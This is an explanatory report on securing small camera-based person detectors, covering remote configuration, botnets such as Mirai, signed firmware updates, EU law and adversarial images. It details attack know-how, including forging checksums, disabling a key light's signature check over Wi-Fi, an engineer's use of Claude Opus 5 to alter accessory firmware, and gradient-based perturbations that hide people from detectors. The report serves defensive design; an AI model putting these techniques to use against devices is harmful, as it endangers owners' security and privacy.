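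The signatures take time to verify. Loading a container's metadata took 91 milliseconds on one board but 8.8 seconds on another, where the operating system did not use the chip's encryption circuit. Without signature checks, it took about 19 milliseconds on both boards. A minimal container and the software to run it needed about 56 KB of storage and 18 KB of working memory, about 5% and 14% of what Saha and colleagues' typical microcontroller has. Reading up to 255 bytes from a service took 4 milliseconds, compared with 11 microseconds in the system TinyContainer is built on.

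A device can avoid most of the danger of model files if the container supplies only the weights and the firmware already holds a compiled program for a network of fixed structure. The supplier of the weights then cannot add a layer or change an array's size, provided that the firmware accepts exactly the expected number of bytes. On one board, a small network took 0.51 seconds this way, compared with 48 seconds when an interpreter ran the arithmetic as WebAssembly instructions and 0.44 seconds when those instructions were compiled to machine code beforehand. The device supports only one network structure at a time, and container providers have to trust the firmware with their weights, which may be valuable.

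Buil and colleagues also ran a container that never finished. An ordinary WebAssembly system let it block the other containers indefinitely, whereas TinyContainer stopped it the first time it exceeded its limit. This is good evidence that the time limits work. Memory protection depends on the assumption that the WebAssembly system, which makes up about 44 KB of the code, has no serious flaws. The researchers also assume that attackers can load hostile containers over a network but have no physical access to the device, so their results do not apply to an attacker who has taken a module off a wall.

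If a device has to run code from several organisations, containers with limited rights are much safer than a loader that gives every program full control. The camera module has one maker and one program, so a container system would add code that reads outside files but would have no other programs to isolate. A maker who expects to retrain the detector could adopt only the fixed structure with replaceable weights. Forged weights could still make the module miss a burglar, so its safety would depend on how it received new weights and verified their sender.

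## Leaving out remote configuration

Remote configuration is any change to a device's behaviour that someone makes over a network. A maker who wants to retrain the detector after selling it usually sends the new weights this way. On the connected camera module, remote configuration covers the administration page, the owner's cloud account, the threshold and the downloader that replaces the model. It also includes a remote restart command, because restarting the module every second would stop it from detecting anyone.

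Telemetry is data that a device sends out, such as a message to the owner's phone that somebody is at the door. A local setting is a change made at the device itself, with a button or cable. Remote configuration can be secure when telemetry is not. Beardsley's *Meari MQTT broker missing per-device subscribe ACL* (May 2026) describes a flaw in the cloud service behind Meari's cameras. The server checked whether an account was allowed to send messages to a camera, but not whether it was allowed to read that camera's messages. Anyone with an ordinary account could therefore receive alerts from strangers' cameras, some with links to pictures. The researcher who found the flaw saw messages from more than 2,000 cameras within minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors, Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws*.

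This flaw let an attacker spy on the owners but not change their cameras' settings, so leaving out remote configuration would not have protected them. A camera module that sends alerts but accepts no settings would have the same weakness. It would also still receive packets from its router, so flaws in its network code would remain a risk.

### Guessed passwords

Remote configuration needs a way to tell the owner from a stranger, and on many devices that is only a password. The Mirai botnet, a large group of hijacked devices under one operator's control, showed in 2016 how little protection a password can give. Mirai scanned the internet for devices and tried 62 common default usernames and passwords on them, according to *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets* (2016), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It infected the devices it could log in to and used them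 to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) put its peak at 600,000 infections. Most of the devices were routers, cameras and video recorders, but Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* also lists air-quality monitors.

Mirai stayed in working memory, so restarting a device removed it. But CISA warned that a device could quickly become infected again if its owner reconnected it before changing the password. Similarly, unplugging the camera module would remove an attacker only until the next successful login.

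Default passwords are still in use a decade later. Jaffe (2026), in *Compromised DVRs and Finding Them in the Wild*, writes that thousands of video recorders are open to the internet, many with only the password they shipped with. Between 17 June and 22 July 2026, one operator took over more than 14,530 cameras made by Dahua, mostly in Ukraine and Russia. The operator had accidentally published the attack logs, which the security firm Hunt.io found. IntelFusions' *One command exposed a 14,500 camera hijacking operation* (2026) gives the breakdown:

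- 12,324 cameras (85%) through password guessing
- 1,923 (13%) through flaws that bypassed the login
- 283 (2%) through the maker's cloud relay, using the camera's serial number

Giving every camera its own random password would probably have stopped most of these attacks. Letting owners choose their own passwords is less reliable, since Financial News reports that hacked home cameras in a South Korean police case had passwords made of repeated characters or simple sequences. No password would have helped on the 1,923 cameras where the attacker bypassed the login. The attacker also created a hidden account on those cameras that, according to SecurityWeek's *Threat Actor Hacks 14,000 IP Cameras in Ukraine and Russia*, survives a password change and, on most firmware, a factory reset.

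Botnets have grown since Mirai. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes a March 2026 operation against four of them, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together they had hijacked more than three million devices, mostly equipment such as video recorders, web cameras and routers. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits a second, at least 20 times the size of the largest Mirai attack that CISA recorded. The department does not explain how the operators got into the devices, so it is unclear how many they captured through remote configuration.

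Nearly all of these compromised devices are larger computers than a microcontroller. The camera module might be too small to run a botnet's software, but a stranger who guessed its password could still change its threshold.

An attacker may need only a weak password. *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026), a joint advisory from the US National Security Agency and agencies in twelve other countries, describes how Russian intelligence officers scan for routers with a default password on their remote management protocol, then send an ordinary management request that makes the router copy its settings to a server the officers control. In 2025 the FBI reported that the officers had collected settings files from thousands of devices in a year, and had altered the settings on some of them to let themselves back in.

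### Cloud accounts

Home routers normally block connections that start from outside, which should hide the module's administration page from the internet. Many makers bypass this block with a cloud relay. The device opens a connection to the maker's server and keeps it open, and the server sends the owner's commands back through it. The router allows this because the connection started inside the home network.

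The relay therefore also carries an attacker's commands past the router. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Dahua Cameras Hijacked Through Cloud Access, Even Behind Firewalls* reported attacks of this kind. A burglar who steals an owner's cloud password gains control of that owner's module, which a better password can help prevent. An intruder on the maker's server could change the settings of every module that connects to it, and owners can do nothing to secure that server.

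### Altered messages, thresholds and models

An attacker can also change a legitimate command in transit. For example, if the owner's app sends the integer threshold 26, someone impersonating the router could change it to 127 before it reaches the module. Authenticated encryption prevents this, because the module would detect the change and reject the message.

That protection takes up room on a small chip. Huckelberry and colleagues report that Mbed TLS, a library that provides the encryption used for secure websites, needs 45 to 300 KB of storage, about 5% to 30% of what a typical microcontroller has, before adding the networking software. They doubt that many such devices could run it alongside a model. Lighter protocols are available, but weaknesses in how devices pair have left Bluetooth Low Energy, one of the most common, open to eavesdropping and alteration. The fixed module receives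 no commands, so it doesn't need this protection.

However attackers get in, they may only want to change a number. The closest real cases come from industrial equipment. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (2025) describes intruders who changed water pressure values at a water facility, set off false alarms by manipulating a fuel tank gauge, and altered temperature and humidity levels in a grain silo. None of these incidents involved a neural network, but a detector's threshold is also a number an attacker might want to change.

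A small change to a threshold may be harder to notice than a large one. If the threshold is set to 127, the owner will probably notice the first time they test the module. At 90, a score of about 0.85, the module may still detect the owner standing right in front of it but miss someone farther away.

Settings that seem to have little to do with detection can be just as useful to a burglar. Cybernews' *TP-Link Tapo camera flaw lets hackers seize full control* reports a flaw that let someone on the same network change a home camera's Wi-Fi settings without logging in, which could disconnect it. The researchers who found the flaw also took full control of the camera by bypassing the login and remotely enabling a hidden, disabled diagnostic tool meant for maintenance and manufacturing. TP-Link has released fixes, and there is no evidence that anyone used the flaws against real owners.

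Replacing the model gives the attacker the most control, because they can choose which people the module misses. Huckelberry and colleagues describe Minerva, an update system for small devices that protects new firmware only with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A checksum can reveal accidental damage, but unlike a digital signature it can't show who sent the file, because anyone can calculate a correct checksum for a forged file.

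### What the severity scores measure

The survey ranks eleven attacks, including these, by severity score. Under CVSS, a score of 7.0 or more is high and a score from 4.0 to 6.9 is medium.

| Attack | Access assumed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting and altering messages | Same network or radio range | 7.5 |
| Tampering with model updates | Same network or radio range | 7.5 |
| Eavesdropping | Same network or radio range | 6.5 |
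| Writing to memory through a port | Physical | 6.1 |
| Fault injection | Physical | 5.7 |
| Reading memory through a port | Physical | 4.6 |
| Measuring power use or radio emissions | Physical | 4.2 |
| Adversarial inputs | Physical | 4.2 |
| Copying the model through its answers | Physical | 4.2 |
| Planting a hidden fault in the model | Physical | 4.2 |
| Recovering training data from the model | Physical | 4.2 |

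The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, by choosing the inputs to the CVSS formula. For attacks like these, whose effects stay within the device, version 3.1 of the formula is

score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × V × K × P × U

C, I and A measure the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 for high harm and 0 for none. V depends on how close the attacker must be. It is 0.85 if the attacker can be anywhere on the internet, 0.62 if they must be on the same network and 0.2 if they need physical access. K is 0.44 for a difficult attack and 0.77 for an easy one. P is 0.85 if the attacker doesn't need an account, and U is 0.85 if they don't need a victim's help.

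The survey rates altering messages as a difficult attack from the same network, with high harm to confidentiality and integrity. Those ratings give a score of 6.8 (5.18 + 1.62), but the survey lists 7.5. Tampering with updates does come to 7.5, making it the only one of the eleven attacks with a high score under the formula. If the attacker could send the false update from anywhere on the internet, the score would rise to 8.1.

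Much of the gap between the top and bottom of the table comes from V. The scores also leave out how likely an attack is and how many devices it would affect. The scores for copying one module's memory with a cable and for replacing the model on every module sold differ by only 2.9 points.

Huckelberry and colleagues also left the surrounding network infrastructure out of their analysis, which is a larger omission. The table therefore has no row for a guessed password or a hijacked cloud account, though password guessing accounted for most of the cameras in the Dahua campaign. The two other attacks at the top of the table mainly concern telemetry, since the survey describes an attacker who reads or alters results as they leave the device. A device that sent alerts by radio would still be exposed to both, even if its maker had removed the settings page and the model downloader.

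### A fixed sensor behind a connected host

A device without a radio can sometimes still be reached from the internet through a computer it is plugged into. In 2025 researchers at Eclypsium, a firmware security company, showed that an attacker who had taken over a computer could rewrite the firmware of a webcam plugged into it. The two webcam models, sold by Lenovo, did not check who had made new firmware. An altered webcam could act as a keyboard and infect the computer again, even after the owner had wiped it and reinstalled the operating system. Lenovo has since released a fix.

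The attacker never touched the webcam. A setting changed over a wire is therefore local only if the machine at the other end has no network connection. By that standard, the Person Sensor's settings were remotely configurable whenever its host was online, although the sensor had no networking of its own.

The fixed camera module does better, since its firmware takes no input from the output wire. An intruder on the home computer can still switch the module off if the computer powers it, but the module has no stored settings to corrupt, so it works normally again as soon as the power returns.

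If the module sends its score instead of a yes or no, and the computer compares the score with a threshold, the module has no remote configuration but the alarm system does. An intruder who raises the threshold on the computer makes the alarm miss burglars, just as if they had raised the threshold inside the module.

Keeping the threshold on the computer does let the owner undo the damage by restoring the computer, without opening or replacing the module. But anyone who can read the scores learns more about the model. A score shows how close a picture came to counting as a person, which helps someone looking for a picture that will fool the detector.

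### When the threshold is wrong

The main argument for remote configuration is that a maker can't choose the right threshold for every place in advance. Suppose a module that controls the lights in an empty corridor checks one picture a second, and a poster of a face makes it report a person once in every 1,000 pictures. The lights will come on about 86 times a day. If a higher threshold cuts the rate to one in 10,000, they will come on about nine times a day.

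Without remote configuration, a technician has to adjust each device in person. That is manageable for one doorbell, but an office building might have 200 modules, and at ten minutes each a technician would need more than 33 hours to adjust them all. Huckelberry and colleagues say that models also need updates to adapt to their surroundings, and that updating devices by hand is laborious.

A physical switch is enough for most homes. The maker could put two tiny switches inside the casing, which together have four positions. At power-on the firmware reads them as a number from 0 to 3 and picks one of four thresholds that the maker has tested:

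| Position | Minimum score | Integer in the firmware |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 77 |

The switches can produce only four values, so the firmware has no invalid setting to handle. A burglar could open the casing and choose 0.8, but would have to do this at every module, and someone with that much access could cut the output wire instead.

Having 200 modules might instead justify letting a network message select one of the same four thresholds, but not supply a number. Someone with a stolen password could then set the threshold no higher than 0.8, and the maker can measure beforehand how many people the module misses at that setting. The choices should not include "off". NSA and its partners recommend similar limits for routers that must keep an old management protocol. They advise owners to make its access read-only and, more generally, to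 restrict what the protocol can reach to a list of permitted items.

Limiting the threshold to four values restricts remote configuration but does not remove it. The radio and the code that reads messages remain, and a flaw in that code could let an attacker bypass the limit. A building that already has a central lighting computer could avoid this by wiring the modules to it and keeping the threshold there, within the same four values. An intruder on that computer could bypass the limit but could not alter the modules.

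None of these arrangements can correct every error in the field. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the module miss more people, and lowering it does the reverse. If the model gives people in dark coats lower scores than the poster, no threshold will detect the people and ignore the poster. The operator would have to move the poster or the camera, or get a new model.

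## Giving up updates: what it prevents and what it costs

A fixed module accepts no updates, so changing the code or model of one already on a wall means replacing the whole module. This prevents a powerful attack in which someone takes over the update path and uses it to replace the device's software. It also means that a flaw found after the sale can't be fixed in the usual way, with an update.

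### How a signed update works

Suppose the maker of the connected module wants to correct a mistake in its Wi-Fi code. The module is running version 7.

1. The maker builds version 8 and signs the whole package, including the model and the version number.
2. The module downloads the package into a spare area of flash while version 7 keeps running.
3. The module checks the signature, as a chip with signed boot does at power-on.
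4. The module compares version numbers and rejects any package that is not newer than version 7.
5. The module restarts. A boot program that nobody can rewrite checks the signature again and starts version 8 on trial.
6. If version 8 processes frames normally for a minute, it records that it works. If it crashes, the watchdog restarts the chip, and the boot program finds no such record and goes back to version 7.

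The version check can block the fallback. Chips can store the lowest version they will accept in bits that a program can set but never clear. If the module raised this minimum to 8 as soon as the download finished and version 8 then crashed, the boot program would reject version 7 as too old, and the module would stop working. The module should therefore raise the minimum only after version 8 passes its trial. For faults that appear later, a 2025 guide from ETSI, a European standards organisation, suggests that the maker sign the old code again under a higher number.

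The fallback copy of the firmware takes up the most storage. If the model needs 250 KB, like Espressif's, and the rest of the firmware needs 100 KB, two copies fill 700 KB of a typical chip's 1 MB. The boot program and the signature check probably add a few tens of kilobytes, depending on the encryption library and the chip. Overwriting the old version in place would save 350 KB, but a power cut halfway through would leave the module with no working firmware.

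The maker also has to keep the private key safe for as long as the product is in use. Anyone who steals it can sign firmware for every unit, and if the maker loses it, it can never update any of them. ETSI's guide also describes a less demanding arrangement, in which a hub in the home checks updates and authenticates them to the device using a secret they share. Anyone who extracts that secret can forge updates, so each device should have its own.

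An update path can also give attackers a copy of the firmware. *TP-Link Tapo C200* (evilsocket, 2025), a study of a home camera, reports that anyone could list and download every version of TP-Link's firmware from its server without logging in. An attacker can compare two versions to see which code the maker corrected, then attack devices that still run the old one. Because the fixed module takes no updates, its maker never has to publish the firmware.

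### Five accessories in 13 hours

A case from August 2026 shows what an unprotected update path allows. In *Everything I own, owned*, Chaz Schlarp describes giving Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, the firmware and update program for each of five computer accessories. The model had to work out how each accessory accepted updates, what checks it made and what hidden functions it had. Schlarp is a senior security engineer at Amazon, according to TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus*. Over two weeks of evenings, the model worked for about 13 hours and Schlarp typed 98 prompts.

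| Device | Connection | Model's working time | Check on new firmware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insta360 webcam | USB | 3.7 hours | Checksum | Altered firmware installed; the recording light stays off |
| ASUS monitor | USB | 1.2 hours | Checksum | Code to change found, but nothing installed |
| Shure microphone | USB | 4.2 hours | Nothing effective | Hidden command shell found |
| Elgato video capture stick | USB | 1.5 hours | None | Working update program built overnight, unattended |
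| Elgato key light | Wi-Fi | 2.4 hours | Digital signature | Check bypassed; altered firmware installed |

Schlarp therefore installed altered firmware on two of the five devices. Nobody had to touch the webcam, because a computer could send it new firmware and tell it to restart. A checksum did not prevent this, because the model recalculated it after changing the code. The monitor had two areas of flash for a fallback image, which protects against a failed update but not a malicious one.

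The key light is the most instructive case because its maker had signed the updates properly. The light checked the signature only when it installed an update, using the same firmware that handled messages from the network. One of those messages could write to the light's memory, so anyone on the same Wi-Fi network could switch off the check with a single request. The light then accepted Schlarp's firmware. An unchangeable boot program that checked the signature again at power-on, as in step 5, would have rejected the altered firmware.

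This is one engineer's account, but Schlarp tested most of the findings on the devices themselves. It shows how little work such an attack now takes, though not how often criminals attempt one. Schlarp worries about a worm, a program that spreads by itself, that could work out how to alter each accessory it found on an infected computer. Previously, somebody had to study every accessory model separately and needed the hardware to test the result. In Schlarp's case the AI model did the studying, and a worm could test its changes on the accessories attached to the computer it had infected.

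Such a worm would have nothing to modify in the fixed module. The connected module could also resist it, but only if the signature check, the boot program and all code able to write to memory worked correctly.

### When nobody can correct the code

Locking firmware so that attackers can't change it also makes the firmware's flaws permanent. In April 2026 the security company Kaspersky (2026) disclosed a flaw in the boot code that the factory builds into seven series of Qualcomm chips, which are used in phones, car components and industrial equipment. The flaw affects a recovery mode that lets a repairer's computer load software before the operating system starts. With a few minutes' physical access, an attacker can use the flaw to bypass the checks on the device's software and, in some cases, take full control.

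Kaspersky reported the flaw to Qualcomm in March 2025. According to OffSeq's *Breaking down the new Qualcomm chip vulnerability*, nobody can patch existing chips, and Qualcomm plans to correct future designs. Until owners replace their devices, they can only guard them and choose repair shops carefully.

Many of these chips are in products that receive updates, but the updates don't help because the flaw is in code that runs before any updated software. Even a device with signed updates therefore has some code that nobody can repair, and its maker should keep that code small. Giving up updates makes the rest of the firmware impossible to repair too.

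The fixed module may have a similar recovery mode, because many microcontrollers come with a built-in program from the chip maker that accepts new firmware over a cable. The module's maker can't delete that program, so the chip needs to have a permanent way to disable it.

A flaw in the module's preprocessing code could let a passer-by take control with a specially prepared picture. Kaspersky warns that malware on a phone can fake a restart, and that only a complete loss of power is certain to remove it. The module has no battery, so unplugging it removes the malware. But the passer-by can attack again with the same picture until somebody replaces the module. A weakness in the model lasts just as long, since nobody can load a retrained one.

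### What the law asks of a maker

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires products with digital elements both to limit their attack surfaces, including external interfaces, and to allow security updates that address their flaws. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. The duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting has applied since 11 September 2026, and also covers products sold earlier.

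A device without a radio can still fall under the Act, which covers products whose intended or foreseeable use includes a data connection to another device, and counts wires and electrical interfaces as connections. A module wired to a home computer is almost certainly covered. The maker of a module that only switches a lamp might argue that it is not covered, but buyers could easily connect it to something else.

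The two requirements above apply only "where applicable", based on the maker's own risk assessment. A maker may leave one out if it clearly justifies this, for example because the requirement is incompatible with the nature of the product. A fixed-function device seems a reasonable candidate. The Act also does not require *automatic* updates for components that mainly go into other products, which would help a company selling the bare module to lighting manufacturers.

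A second list covers how makers handle flaws after the sale, and it gives them much less discretion. The European Commission says in its published FAQ that makers must comply with the whole list throughout the support period. One item requires a way to distribute updates securely, so that flaws are "fixed or mitigated in a timely manner". The Act has no express exemption for a device that nobody can update.

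The maker's best argument is that a remedy doesn't have to be a patch. Depending on the risk, the Commission accepts advisories, changes to manuals and instructions for disabling a feature. In one of its examples, an office printer has a debugging port left on, but an attacker could use it only after breaking a seal, taking the printer apart and soldering, so documenting the problem and advising users may be enough. In another, the manufacturer of a router with a faulty library that the firmware never calls may wait until the next regular release to remove it. The fixed module has no next release, so its maker could remove such code only from units not yet built.

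These answers do not settle whether sending a replacement module counts as distributing a fix. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidance is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Until somebody tests the question, a maker who sells a fixed device in the EU should at least:

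- assess the risks and put in writing why updates are unsuitable for the device
- support it for five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter, and for longer if people will keep it longer
- tell buyers the month and year in which support ends
- list the software components, test the product regularly and publish an address for reporting flaws
- send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw
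- have a remedy ready, which for a serious flaw means replacing or recalling the units

Unsold stock is another expense. Every unit must be free of known exploitable flaws when the maker first supplies it, even if the design is years old. The maker can patch connected modules in its warehouse before shipping them, but it would have to scrap ones that can't be updated or replace their chips. The Act also refers to a separate EU directive on defective products, under which a maker may be liable for damage caused by a lack of security updates, even if it was not at fault.

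ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), better known as EN 303 645, is the main European standard for household devices. It covers consumer devices connected to a network, so it applies to the connected module and probably not to the fixed one. It requires a secure update mechanism unless limited resources rule one out. Leaving updates out of a networked device purely to reduce its attack surface doesn't fit that exception, although the standard separately accepts that some individual components may be unchangeable for security reasons.

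For any device without software updates, ETSI recommends that the maker publish the reason, along with how and for how long it will replace the hardware. The owner should also be able to isolate the device and replace it. In an example from ETSI's guide, the owner of a flawed temperature sensor disconnects it from the network and reads the temperature from the sensor itself. The fixed module happens to meet the last two recommendations, since it can go on switching a lamp with no computer attached, and another unit with the same output wire can take its place.

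### Comparing the expected harm

Whether to give up updates depends on how likely each kind of failure is and what it would cost. For one module,

expected cost = flaws per year × years × cost per flaw + chance of abuse per year × years × harm per abuse

"Flaws" here means serious ones that need a remedy, and "abuse" means that somebody uses the update path to install hostile firmware across the whole product line. All the numbers in the following example are invented, with ten years of service:

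| | Fixed, no updates | Connected, signed updates | Connected, no updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws per year | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cost per module of each flaw | $40 (replacement) | $0.50 (patch) | $40 (replacement) |
| Chance of abuse per year | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Harm per module of abuse | None | $100 | None |
| Expected cost over ten years | $0.80 | $1.50 | $40.00 |

On these numbers, the fixed module is the cheapest option, and keeping the radio while dropping updates is by far the worst. Giving up updates makes sense only once the maker has removed most of the code likely to need them.

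The result depends heavily on the fixed module's rate of serious flaws, which nobody has measured for firmware this small. If the module had more than about one serious flaw every 270 years, the connected module with updates would be cheaper. Tan and colleagues' survey suggests a low rate for a device without communication code, but it gives shares of flaws rather than yearly rates. The chance of abuse is no better known, and severity scores such as Huckelberry and colleagues' do not estimate it.

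If the yearly rates stay the same, doubling the years in service doubles every cost in the table and leaves their order unchanged. But a maker may stop sending updates while the modules are still in use. If support for the connected module ended after five years, its last five years would match the third column, and its expected cost would rise from $1.50 to about $21. A buyer who expects to keep a device longer than its maker will support it should give more weight to the fixed version.

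The averages also don't show that each loss would come all at once. If the maker has sold 100,000 modules, abuse of the update path would cost $10 million, and a serious flaw in the fixed module would cost $4 million. A small company might not survive either loss, so it could reasonably prefer the option with the smaller worst case even if the averages were equal.

### What cheaper flaw-finding changes

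AI tools are increasing several of these numbers. The security firm Bishop Fox gave a Claude model a one-line instruction to decrypt the firmware of a SonicWall network appliance. With only occasional help, the model worked out the encryption scheme, found the key on the appliance and decrypted the firmware, repeating work that a senior researcher at the firm had done by hand. Willison (2026), a programmer, makes a related point about devices in the home. People could always take them apart to see how they worked, but it was rarely worth the effort before coding agents made it easier.

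A small program gives an attacker's tools less code to search, and its maker can run the same tools over all of it before locking the flash. Makers of larger software can use AI to speed up repairs. Willison reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to find and then fix flaws in its Firefox browser. This works because Mozilla can send Firefox's users a new version. The fixed module gets one thorough search, with the tools available the year it ships, while attackers can search it again every year with better ones.

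Suppose better tools triple the table's rate of serious flaws but the signatures on updates remain secure. The expected cost then rises to $2.40 for the fixed module, $2.50 for the connected module with updates, and $120 for the connected module without updates.

### Between a fixed device and an open one

A maker can avoid both a permanent lock and a radio link by accepting signed updates only by wire. ETSI's guide describes a device that takes them from a USB stick, which the owner prepares with a program from the manufacturer. Updating by wire is still risky if the cable leads to a computer that is online, as Schlarp's webcam shows. The module should therefore accept an update only while somebody holds down a button inside the casing, wired so that no software can imitate it. The boot program should check the signature, so that a flaw in other code can't switch off the check.

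The same invented numbers can be used to check whether this is worthwhile. If an update by wire costs $10 in labour instead of $40 for a new module, it saves $30 for each flaw. With 0.02 flaws expected in ten years, the saving is 60 cents a module. The socket, the button and the extra flash would have to cost less than that, before counting the risk that the new path has a flaw. At the tripled rate the saving is $1.80, which might well pay for the parts.

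Another option is to make the module easy to swap. If it plugs into a socket with three contacts, two for power and one for the result, the owner can replace it without tools. The maker can correct the code and retrain the model in each new batch, while each unit stays fixed. This works well for a doorbell but is less attractive for 200 modules in office ceilings. The maker also has to keep producing compatible units for the whole support period, and replacing hardware creates waste that a software update avoids.

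The third option is an expiry date, after which the owner should replace the module even if it seems to work. This limits how long an undiscovered flaw can remain in service, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require an end date for support anyway. Printing the date on the casing needs no code and is better than making the module shut itself down. To shut itself down, the module would have to keep a count of its running hours through power cuts, which requires storage that the firmware can write to. A burglar who knew the date could also take advantage of an alarm sensor that stopped working on schedule.

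## Adversarial inputs: hostile data that the device handles correctly

Even with locked firmware, the camera module must accept pictures from strangers, and some of them may have prepared a picture to make it give a wrong result.

Hostile data can be malformed or adversarial, and a device maker can eliminate only the malformed kind. A malformed input breaks an assumption in a program, as does a network packet whose length field is wrong. A raw image frame has a fixed size, and every value a byte can hold is a valid brightness, so no frame can be malformed.

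The firmware can still contain an arithmetic mistake that only certain colours trigger. If it converts each pixel separately, the maker can test all 16.8 million colours on a laptop before the device ships. Steps that combine neighbouring pixels, such as shrinking the picture, have too many input combinations to test, so the maker must calculate the largest and smallest results they can produce and check that both fit in the variables that store them. After these checks, an attacker can no longer exploit the device with malformed frames.

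An adversarial input satisfies all of the device's assumptions about its input, so no format check can reject it. The attack requires only a model and a way to supply it with images, and a person detector needs both to work.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a picture x is a list of numbers from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and f(x) is the module's answer. An attacker adds a list of changes, δ, to get a new picture x′. The new picture is adversarial if

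x′ = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here ε (epsilon) is the most that any one number may change. Researchers keep it small enough that a person would hardly notice the difference and would give the same answer for both pictures. With ε = 4/255, each number can move by up to four of the 255 steps between black and white.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a detector with a single layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products:

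t(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

The constant b comes from training, and a higher total t means that the picture looks more like a person. Adding δ changes the total by

t(x + δ) − t(x) = Σ wᵢδᵢ

To push the total down as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then lowers the total by ε|wᵢ|, and together they lower it by

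ε × Σ |wᵢ|

No other change within the limit can do more.

A grey picture of 96 by 96 pixels has 9,216 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, an illustrative figure, their sizes add up to 92.16. With ε = 4/255, the total can move by 92.16 × 4/255, or about 1.45. A colour picture has three times as many numbers, so with weights of the same size the total could move by about 4.3.

A shift of 1.45 is enough to hide someone. A detector like this one turns the total, t, into a score with the formula score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). A score of 0.85 corresponds to a total of about 1.73. The attack lowers the total to 0.28, which gives a score of 0.57. With a threshold of 0.6, the module reports that nobody is there.

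Random noise of the same size is almost harmless. If all the weights had the same size and every pixel moved four steps up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by about 0.015. The attacker's changes move the total 96 times as far (the square root of the number of pixels) because they all push it in the same direction. A detector can therefore work with a grainy camera and still fail against changes that nobody can see.

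### Finding the changes without the weights

A real detector has many layers, so its total is not a plain sum. For small changes it behaves roughly like one, though, with weights that differ from picture to picture. The gradient supplies these weights. It is a list of how much the model's error would grow if each number in the picture rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, uses it just as in the single-layer case. Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing TinyML Security*, write the method as

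x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where J measures how wrong a model with weights θ is about a picture x whose correct answer is y. The sign is +1 or −1 for each number. A slower method, projected gradient descent, takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

Both methods require the weights. An attacker who can't copy them from a device but can read its scores could try changes to the picture and keep the ones that lower the score. The fixed module gives only a yes or no, so the attacker learns nothing from most trials. The attacker can instead prepare the picture on a different model and rely on transfer, the tendency of a picture that fools one model to fool others trained for the same task. Models trained on similar pictures tend to separate "person" from "nobody" in similar places.

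Early evidence on small devices was weak. Shah and colleagues prepared misleading inputs on a workstation and tested them on a gesture recogniser running on an ESP32 microcontroller and a handwritten-digit reader running on a Raspberry Pi, a small Linux computer. The gesture recogniser got 12% of inputs wrong with perturbations of size ε = 0.01, 31% at 0.1 and 96% at 0.9. The digit reader got only 4.3% wrong at 0.03 and 67.9% at 0.31. On the usual scale, 0.31 is nearly a third of the range from black to white, an easily visible change. The inputs worked equally well on the workstation and the devices, as expected, since both did nearly the same arithmetic.

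Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested whether quantization protects a model. One model they tested was the kind that the camera module would use, a person detector for 96-by-96 pictures in 8-bit format that got 91.0% of test pictures right. Quantization does make the gradient hard to find. Rounding turns the model's smooth response into steps, so a small change to the picture often has no effect and the attacker can't tell which way to change it. On a separate model that sorts pictures into ten categories, 70% of the estimated gradient values were zero at 32 bits and 88% at 8 bits.

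An attacker can avoid this problem by working on the 32-bit version and transferring the result. When Costa and Pinto applied one trial-and-error method directly to the 8-bit person detector, the detector was still 86.0% accurate, but its accuracy was 67.7% when they ran the method on the 32-bit version first. AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks, left it only 2.2% accurate after the same transfer. The distortion they report works out to about one brightness step for each number changed. Other attacks transferred badly. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the 8-bit model still classified 69.9% of DeepFool's pictures correctly, probably because rounding often cancelled such a small change.

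An attacker is unlikely to have the 32-bit version, since a maker would normally keep it private. In their 2026 experiments, Huckelberry and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read only the yes or no on the output pin. They trained a copy on 50,000 of these answers. It was only 72% accurate as a detector, but it agreed with the original on 82% of pictures. They used the copy to alter 1,000 test pictures by up to 8/255, then showed the altered pictures to the original.

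| What the attacker has | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights in 32-bit form | AutoAttack, transferred to the 8-bit model | 91.0% | 2.2% |
| The model's scores | Square Attack: adds random squares, keeps those that help; changes of about 0.01 | 91.0% | 86.0% |
| The model's scores | Square Attack with much larger changes | 91.0% | 64.6% |
| Only yes or no | Boundary Attack: searches along the edge between the two answers | 91.0% | 91.0% |
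| Only yes or no | Copy trained on 50,000 answers | 86.1% | 73.4% |

The last row comes from Huckelberry and colleagues and the others from Costa and Pinto. Both groups tested small person detectors built to the same benchmark but trained them separately, so the starting accuracy differs.

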